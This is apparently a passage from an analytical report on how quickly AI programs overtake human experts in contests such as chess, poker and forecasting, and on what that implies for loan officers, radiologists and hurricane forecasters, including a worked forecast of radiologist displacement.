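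*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, January 2015) argued from chess, Go, backgammon and poker that programs usually take decades to cross the range of human skill, and that more general AI might be slow too. Image recognition programs crossed that range later in 2015, which is consistent with the argument because Grace had already listed narrow perceptual tasks among the likely exceptions.

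The intervals are often much shorter if measured from when a program is already as good as a strong professional. The later of the two AlphaGo versions appeared five months after the earlier one and beat it in 89 games out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. That figure is probably inflated, since matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate gains, but even half of it would be very fast. Chess programs took about 18 years to gain the 350 points between Deep Thought and Rybka. In no-limit poker, programs went from clearly losing to specialists to clearly beating them in less than 21 months. The Metaculus bots went from 20 points behind the Pros to about one point behind in under a year.

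The last stage tends to be short because the best people are close in skill, as in chess, but it can still take years. Programs that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs started just below expert level and needed about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

### How luck hides a lead

A transition can also look slow because a lead takes a long time to show. Suppose a program gains a small edge on each game, hand or question, while luck moves each result up or down by a typical amount, the spread. Over *N* trials, luck moves the average result by about the spread divided by the square root of *N*. By the usual standard, a lead is clear once the edge is twice that size, which gives

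trials needed = (2 × spread / edge)².

In chess, a player with a lead of 100 Elo points has an expected score of 0.64 per game, which is 0.14 better than even. If the standard deviation of a single game's score is 0.4, the player's edge reaches two standard errors after (2 × 0.4 / 0.14)², or about 33 games. A fund's yearly ratio of return to risk is its edge divided by its standard deviation, and a fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs (2 / 0.5)², or 16 years, to reach the same threshold.

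Poker results vary widely from hand to hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) gives DeepStack's winnings against professionals as 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g), with a margin of error of 220, over 44,852 hands. This implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand, so an edge of 50 mbb/g takes about 920,000 hands to show. At 200 hands an hour, that is 4,600 hours of play.

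AIVAT, a method that Burch and colleagues introduced, removes much of the luck from poker results. Whenever the dealer turns a card, or the program picks at random among its possible actions, the method estimates how much that event helped or hurt and subtracts that amount from the result. It also averages over the other cards the program could have held, which is possible because the researchers know how the program would have played them. The corrections average zero, so a player can't gain by playing to suit the method. AIVAT reduced the spread of results in DeepStack's match by 85%, and therefore cut the number of hands needed for the same precision by a factor of about 44.

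Luck can hide a large difference in skill. One professional was ahead of DeepStack by 87 mbb/g after 3,000 hands, but after correction for luck, DeepStack was ahead by 411 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 138. In a separate series of 28 winner-takes-all matches, DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, but Burch and colleagues estimated its chance of winning each match at 59%, plus or minus about two percentage points.

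For event forecasting, Metaculus's reported margins of error imply a spread of about 18 points per question in spring 2026, down from about 42 a year earlier. The two teams' forecasts had probably become more alike, so fewer questions are now needed to detect a given lead.

| Contest | Edge | Spread | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, a 100-point Elo lead | 0.14 per game | 0.4 | 33 games |
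| Event forecasting by teams | 3 points per question | 18 | 144 questions |
| Fund with a return-to-risk ratio of 0.5 | 0.5 per year | 1 | 16 years |
| No-limit poker, corrected for luck | 0.05 big blinds per hand | 3.6 | About 21,000 hands |
| No-limit poker, uncorrected | 0.05 big blinds per hand | 24 | About 920,000 hands |

These numbers are minimums. With exactly that many trials, the test detects a real edge only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many trials. The formula is also valid only for independent trials, but one political crisis can settle several forecasting questions at once.

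A 50-question tournament, about the length of a Metaculus Cup, can clearly reveal only a lead of at least 5 points per question, even with the fairly small spread between the two teams. Detecting the Pros' spring lead of 1.25 points would take about 830 questions, or more than 16 such tournaments. Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reaches a similar conclusion by simulating contests between a forecaster who always states the true probability and one who misses it by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 questions, the worse forecaster wins about 24% of the time.

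MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that if two people's forecasts typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. MacKay won a mathematics department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, finishing 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and attributes the win to luck.

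A win is even weaker evidence of skill when the field is large. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) reports simulations in which the winner of a big tournament is less likely than one would expect to be among the most accurate forecasters, because there are many mediocre entrants and one of them may be very lucky. This is another reason to be unsure how much the bot's win in the 2026 Cup shows about its skill.

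Luck may also explain some of the blanks for investing. Even with 19 years of data, the 3.3-point gap between systematic and discretionary macro funds could have been chance. A fund with a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.5 needs 64 years of data to show its skill. Programs may have overtaken most stock pickers some time ago, but there isn't enough evidence to prove it.

### Testing the explanations

Seven explanations come up often, and each has at least one clear exception.

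The most popular explanation for the fast transitions is that programs could easily practice against themselves, but this doesn't fit chess or horse racing. A program can play poker or Go against itself millions of times, and the version of AlphaGo from October 2017 learned only from such games. Chess engines could always play themselves too, yet they took the lead with scoring functions that people had largely written, about 12 years before AlphaZero taught itself the game. In horse racing, Benter succeeded with a few thousand past results, even though races can't be rerun.

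Fast feedback helps explain the contrast between racing, where bettors learn the result within minutes, and long-term investing, where results may take years. Within finance, too, the strongest record belongs to a fund that trades often. But feedback on parole decisions is also slow, and a simple tally still competed with the psychiatrists. Slow feedback holds back human experts as well as programs, so it can lower the standard a program has to meet.

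Growth in computing power seems to explain the pace of progress best in chess, where ratings rose fairly steadily as machines got faster. It seems to explain less in poker, where Pluribus needed little computing power to work out its basic strategy. The formulas that beat clinicians also needed no computer.

Grace suggests that reliance on hardware may have made chess unusually slow. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of computing power. Grace's rough estimate for people is 300 points per doubling of brain size. A doubling is about seven standard deviations of brain size, which has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, so a doubling would correspond to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. If AI gained about as much per doubling of computing power, it would cross the human range much faster than chess engines did. Grace calls each correlation in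 the estimate problematic, and the estimate also treats a correlation between people as though larger brains caused all of the difference.

Image recognition is a good example of how a new method can speed up progress. In 2010 and 2011, every team in the main annual contest mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while every other team still mislabelled at least 25%, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. Even so, the improvement equalled less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though that rate is based on only two years of data.

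No-limit poker is further evidence that new methods mattered. Moravčík and colleagues report that four programs of the older kind, including leading entries from a 2016 competition, could each lose more than 3,000 mbb/g to an opponent built to exploit them, four times what they would lose by folding every hand. DeepStack reduced the game from 10^160 decision points to 10^17 by limiting how far ahead it looked, and then to about 10^7 by considering only a few bet sizes.

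Chess is again the exception, because its engines overtook people through decades of improvements to much the same kind of search. Whether new methods explain the fast transitions is also hard to test, since almost every winning program includes something new and people decide afterwards which novelty mattered.

The money at stake may have sped up the teams betting on races, which stood to win hundreds of millions of dollars. Stock picking offered far more money, but there is no clear date when algorithms took the lead. University researchers built most of the winning poker programs, and the bots that nearly caught the Metaculus Pros in spring 2026 were competing for a prize pool of only $50,000. Secrecy mainly affects how well outsiders can date a transition, and doesn't improve a program's forecasts.

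Opponents can slow a program's progress by adapting to it, as investors did when they traded on published signals. Poker professionals also adapted to Claudico, but adapting failed against Libratus. It probably worked better in markets because participants can copy a winning program, while Libratus's opponents could only try to outplay it.

Rules affect whether algorithms replace people more than how skilled the algorithms become. Regulation helped keep trading on the New York Stock Exchange manual for years after the technology to automate it existed. Chess federations ban engines from human events, which protects the players' work but did not delay the engines' lead. In StarCraft, the rules partly determine whether an algorithm counts as better than people. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it is not allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

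The amount of technology that already existed when work began seems to matter at least as much as any of these factors. Alex Bernstein's chess program ran on one of the first commercial mainframes, whereas Benter started with personal computers and a formula that economists had already developed. Forecasting bots used language models that companies had spent years building for other purposes, and the bots were already not far behind the Pros in the first Metaculus round. Much of the slow work had been done before these later efforts began. Poker is a partial exception, because research was under way by 1997 and the no-limit game still took 20 years.

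### Too few cases to separate the causes

Nine arenas are too few to rank seven causes by importance. Even if each cause were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the causes often occur together. AlphaGo, for example, had self-play, new methods and a great deal of computing power, so it's impossible to tell from this case alone which of them contributed most to its speed.

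The cases are also a biased sample, because people write histories of the contests that machines won. Failures like Benter's unprofitable baseball model are rarely included. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* describes a similar bias in tests of modern AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that up to 2025 the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months in competition mathematics, but only about every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving software. METR warns that most benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to improve on, and that researchers may tend to publish benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. The average of the intervals in this section would therefore probably underestimate how long the transition takes in a contest chosen at random.

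## What the timelines imply for jobs that consist of judgment

Contests are a fairly good guide to whether programs will come to make better predictions than people, but chess and stock picking showed that contest results don't reliably indicate how many people will keep their jobs. A forecast of job losses therefore needs separate estimates of when a program will routinely outperform people and how long employers and customers will take to act on that.

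### Why displacement could be quick, or slow

The main reason to expect faster displacement than in the past is that one model can now be used in many fields. Deep Blue could only play chess, but most event-forecasting bots run on general language models. Ferran Alet, who leads Google DeepMind's cyclone work, said the company uses its everyday weather model for hurricanes rather than a separate one, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

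Programs are also easy to copy. A new radiologist needs more than a decade of education after high school, while a hospital can install a finished program in days. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 program that runs on a single consumer graphics card and checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia in less than a second. At Facebook, machines already make 94% of the decisions about which posts to remove, and at Instagram they make 98%.

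Some of the obstacles make it harder for a program to outperform people, or for anyone to show that it does. If nobody records how decisions turned out, a program has little to learn from, and an employer can't tell whether the program is better than the staff. People may also know things the program isn't given, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

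Other obstacles remain even when a program has a clear lead. Someone has to pay for its mistakes. It may do only part of the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that have to be done together. If the program makes a service cheaper or faster, customers may also buy so much more of it that employers need as many people as before.

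### Loan officers

Programs entered lending early. Fair Isaac, an American company founded in 1956, sold its first scorecard to a lender in 1958. A scorecard is a formula, like those that beat the clinicians, that gives an applicant points for facts such as years in the same job. The lender approves everyone who scores above a cut-off. If a lender earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on one that isn't, it should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 5,000 / 5,500, or 91%.

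Lenders faced few of the obstacles just described, because they saw which borrowers repaid and lost money on bad predictions. From 1974, American laws against discrimination in lending also favoured formulas, because a lender with a scorecard could show that it had applied the same rule to everyone.

Even so, programs took decades to spread from small loans to large ones. Fair Isaac introduced a general-purpose credit score in 1989. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages from lenders, released programs that assess a whole mortgage application and either approve the loan or refer it to a human underwriter. That was 37 years after the first scorecard. Mortgages are larger than consumer loans and may take years to go bad, so lenders had more to lose and learned more slowly.

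Official counts of US loan officers rose from a little over 200,000 in the mid-1990s to more than 300,000 in the early 2020s, though the definition of the job changed and employment swings with the housing market. Judging credit is a much smaller part of the job than it once was, and most loan officers now spend their time finding customers, collecting documents and explaining terms. The total therefore can't show how many people programs replaced at judging credit.

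### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that programs would outperform them within five years, though he added, "It might be 10 years."

The ten years have passed, and hospitals are short of radiologists. Mousa reports that the number of radiologists has kept rising, and that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Places rose to 1,241 in 2026, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), although the share filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%. Fortune (2026) reported about 4,333 open radiology jobs in March, with an average of 130 days to fill a job. By Mousa's figures, average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third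 over that period, so the real increase was closer to a tenth.

Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs more than about the technology. American regulators have approved hundreds of radiology programs, and many beat radiologists on benchmark tests. But most look for one condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply their training data. Of the programs in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

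Regulation and insurance slow adoption further. A program that assists a doctor only has to match similar products already on sale, but the maker of one that works alone must also show that it will reject scans it can't handle. Many malpractice insurers cover only reports that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". One of the few exceptions is IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Its maker agrees to cover the clinic's losses if the program errs while the clinic is following the instructions.

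Breast screening shows that hospitals can also adopt a program before it outperforms radiologists. American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 the public insurer Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra per scan for using it. The payment drove adoption, and by 2010 the software was used in about 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics using such software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

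A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals also found that they spent only 36% of their time reading scans. The rest went on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If a program did all of the reading and the other work per scan stayed the same, each scan would take 64% as much of a radiologist's time. Hospitals would then need the same number of radiologists if they did 56% more scans (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

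Growth on that scale has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive at reading X-rays and 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, partly because faster results made scans more useful. Better scanners also contributed, so a new program may not produce the same growth.

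### Hurricane forecasters

The program's lead over human experts is much clearer in hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center officially forecasts each storm's track, the path its centre will take. Google DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast at nearly every range in the 2025 Atlantic season, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It did so again in 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), which covers the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind's track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones at five days, while its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones.

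Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement it equates to about a decade of normal progress. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, when conventional models first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Two winning seasons in a row are better evidence than this one storm.

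The center began using AI models in late June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended forecasts in 2026. So the official forecasters could see the program's forecasts in 2026 and still did worse than it did. They would probably have had smaller track errors if they had copied it. By that measure, human help with storm tracks may have stopped being useful within about a year of the program's first win. In chess, human help stopped being useful 9 to 12 years after engines began routinely beating human experts.

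Hurricane forecasters also try to keep their forecasts steady. A model may move a storm's track one way and then back six hours later, and an official who acted on every change might order an evacuation and cancel it the same day. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid this. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around, while the official forecast shifted gradually eastward. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Steadiness alone gives the job little protection, though, because a program could steady its forecasts by averaging the last few.

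Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, told AFP that the specialist "becomes more important than ever" because individual models can change wildly between runs, and because an algorithm's track forecast doesn't take account of live aircraft and satellite data on a storm's structure. Specialists also decide which models to trust and how to combine them. Brown has an obvious interest in defending the role, and the track results suggest that specialists' combined forecasts are now less accurate than the best single model. The center has only about a dozen hurricane specialists, too few for employment figures to show a trend. They also issue warnings and brief officials, which the track scores don't measure.

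### When the person has the final say

In hospitals and hurricane forecasting, a program usually advises and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the teams.

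The experiments used different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference by the standard deviation of the results. Teams of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23. Someone who knew in advance which was better would on average have done better to rely on that one alone. The comparison with the better of the two is slightly unfair to the teams, because picking the better result after the fact also favors the luckier one.

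How well human-AI teams performed depended most on whether the people or the AI did better alone. Teams beat both by 0.46 when the people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to ignore the AI. The participants were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they probably couldn't tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Specialists using the mammogram software had a related problem in a 2004 trial. They found about half of the cancers in a set of difficult cases, while a separate group without the software found 68%. Many of those using it seemed to take the absence of a mark as a sign that the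 scan was clear.

Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between options. The average gain on creative tasks was 0.19, but with only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance. On decisions, teams trailed the better partner by an average of 0.27. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

Newer AI has not changed the main result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results also included the AI alone, and in those, teams trailed the better partner by 0.35. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. The AI agents may also have made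 errors that the small human checks missed.

These experiments make it doubtful that a person will keep improving accuracy once a program has a large lead. They are weaker evidence about top professionals, because the participants included students and people recruited online as well as doctors. Employers may also keep a person in charge for reasons other than accuracy. For example, if a hospital's insurer requires a doctor's signature, the doctor keeps the work even if the program would be more accurate alone.

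### Fewer openings for young workers

If programs were already replacing people at judgment, the effect might show up first in hiring, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for such an effect in records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. The study ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could speed up, then compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

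After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in occupations exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in other occupations. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came from less hiring rather than more dismissals or departures, and was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

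Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that AI is probably not the cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They point out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out and just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. In software engineering and customer service, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganised around such a new tool.

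They also explain how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year, it ends the year with no 22-year-olds. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates do not explain well why entry-level workers fared so much worse. The newer payroll data support them. Comparing only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations gives a gap of about 18%, which barely changes after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates. By their main measure, the shortfall also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Adjusting instead for the share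 of graduates in each occupation halves the 18% gap to 9%, which could plausibly be due to chance. But AI may affect graduate jobs most, in which case this adjustment would remove part of its real effect.

Another reason for caution is that young workers in exposed industries fell behind by similar amounts before generative AI existed. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied the same ranking of jobs to government data on the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. They measured how much worse young workers in exposed industries did, compared with both older workers and other industries. The gap was about 15% and 18% after those recessions, and about 16% recently. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but this time they did not clearly do so. In a separate household survey, the recent gap was 12%, but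 it shrank to 2% when Meng and Chen gave each combination of state and occupation equal weight.

Broader figures show little sign of mass displacement. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from Stanford, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A large Danish study found that adopting AI changed people's tasks but not their employment, hours or pay. SIEPR considers it plausible that other causes started the decline in hiring of young people and that AI has contributed since about 2024, which fits the evidence better than the view that AI caused all of the decline or none of it.

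These data are only indirectly about judgment, because the ranking of occupations reflects whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, not whether it makes better decisions than an expert. Radiology also shows that training places can increase while the software improves.

### A worked forecast for radiologists

Radiology offers enough evidence to estimate the dates of a routine lead and of displacement separately. A routine lead means that the best program reliably reads everyday scans from any hospital better than the best radiologists and identifies which of its readings are uncertain. Displacement means that the United States has 10% fewer radiologist jobs than it had when programs first read scans widely without supervision. The ranges below are rough judgments.

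The best recent evidence on radiologists' lead over AI comes from a set of hard diagnoses called Radiology's Last Exam. Researchers at Ashoka University in India first released it in September 2025. Radiologists got 83% right and the best general AI model got about 30%. Within three months a newer model had reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

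The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version, which has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A correct answer gains more points the more confident it is, a wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The best model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but the radiologists led 989 to 758 on the confidence score, out of 2,000 points. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

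At that rate of progress, a model will probably outscore the radiologists on this test in 2027, or by 2029 at the latest. Everyday work in unfamiliar hospitals is harder to master, and programs for diabetic eye disease took about ten years to make the last step to expert level. General models are improving faster, so one to six more years after that seems reasonable, with three the most likely. Models would then routinely outperform radiologists in everyday work sometime between 2028 and 2035, with 2030 as the central estimate.

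The lag depends on rules, on how much of the job programs take over, and on demand:

jobs after *t* years = (1 + yearly growth in scans)^*t* × (1 − share of the work that programs do by then).

In the central case, regulators and insurers allow unsupervised reading five years after the routine lead. Programs then take over the reading, which is 36% of the work, at an even pace over ten years, while the number of scans grows by 3% a year. At the end of those ten years, there are 1.34 times as many scans and people do 64% of the work, so jobs stand at 1.34 × 0.64, or 0.86, of their starting level, a fall of 14%. The fall passes 10% about eight years after unsupervised reading begins, in 2043, so the lag from routine lead to displacement is 13 years.

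The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others at their central values. "Never" means growth in scans keeps jobs from falling by 10%.

| Assumption | Range tried | Date of displacement | Change in jobs after ten years of unsupervised reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of routine lead | 2028 to 2035 | 2041 to 2048 | −14% |
| Delay from rules and insurance | 2 to 10 years | 2040 to 2048 | −14% |
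| Time for programs to spread | 5 to 15 years | 2037 to never | −14% to +2% |
| Yearly growth in scans | 1% to 6% | 2039 to never | −29% to +15% |
| Share of work programs take over | 68% to 18% | 2037 to never | −57% to +10% |

The lag depends most on how much of the work programs take over. The low figure, 18%, means that they do half of the reading. The high figure, 68%, means that they do all of it and half of everything else, such as discussing results with other doctors. If programs took over 68% of the work and the rules changed within two years, displacement would come around 2034, after a lag of only about four years. At the other extreme, displacement would never come.

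Shifting the routine lead by seven years shifts displacement by only seven years, but a different share of the work can prevent displacement altogether. Yet the 36% figure for that share comes from three hospitals in 2012. Many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read scans, so programs could displace them much sooner than those who work in hospitals. A new study of how radiologists spend their time would improve this forecast more than another test of how well programs read scans.
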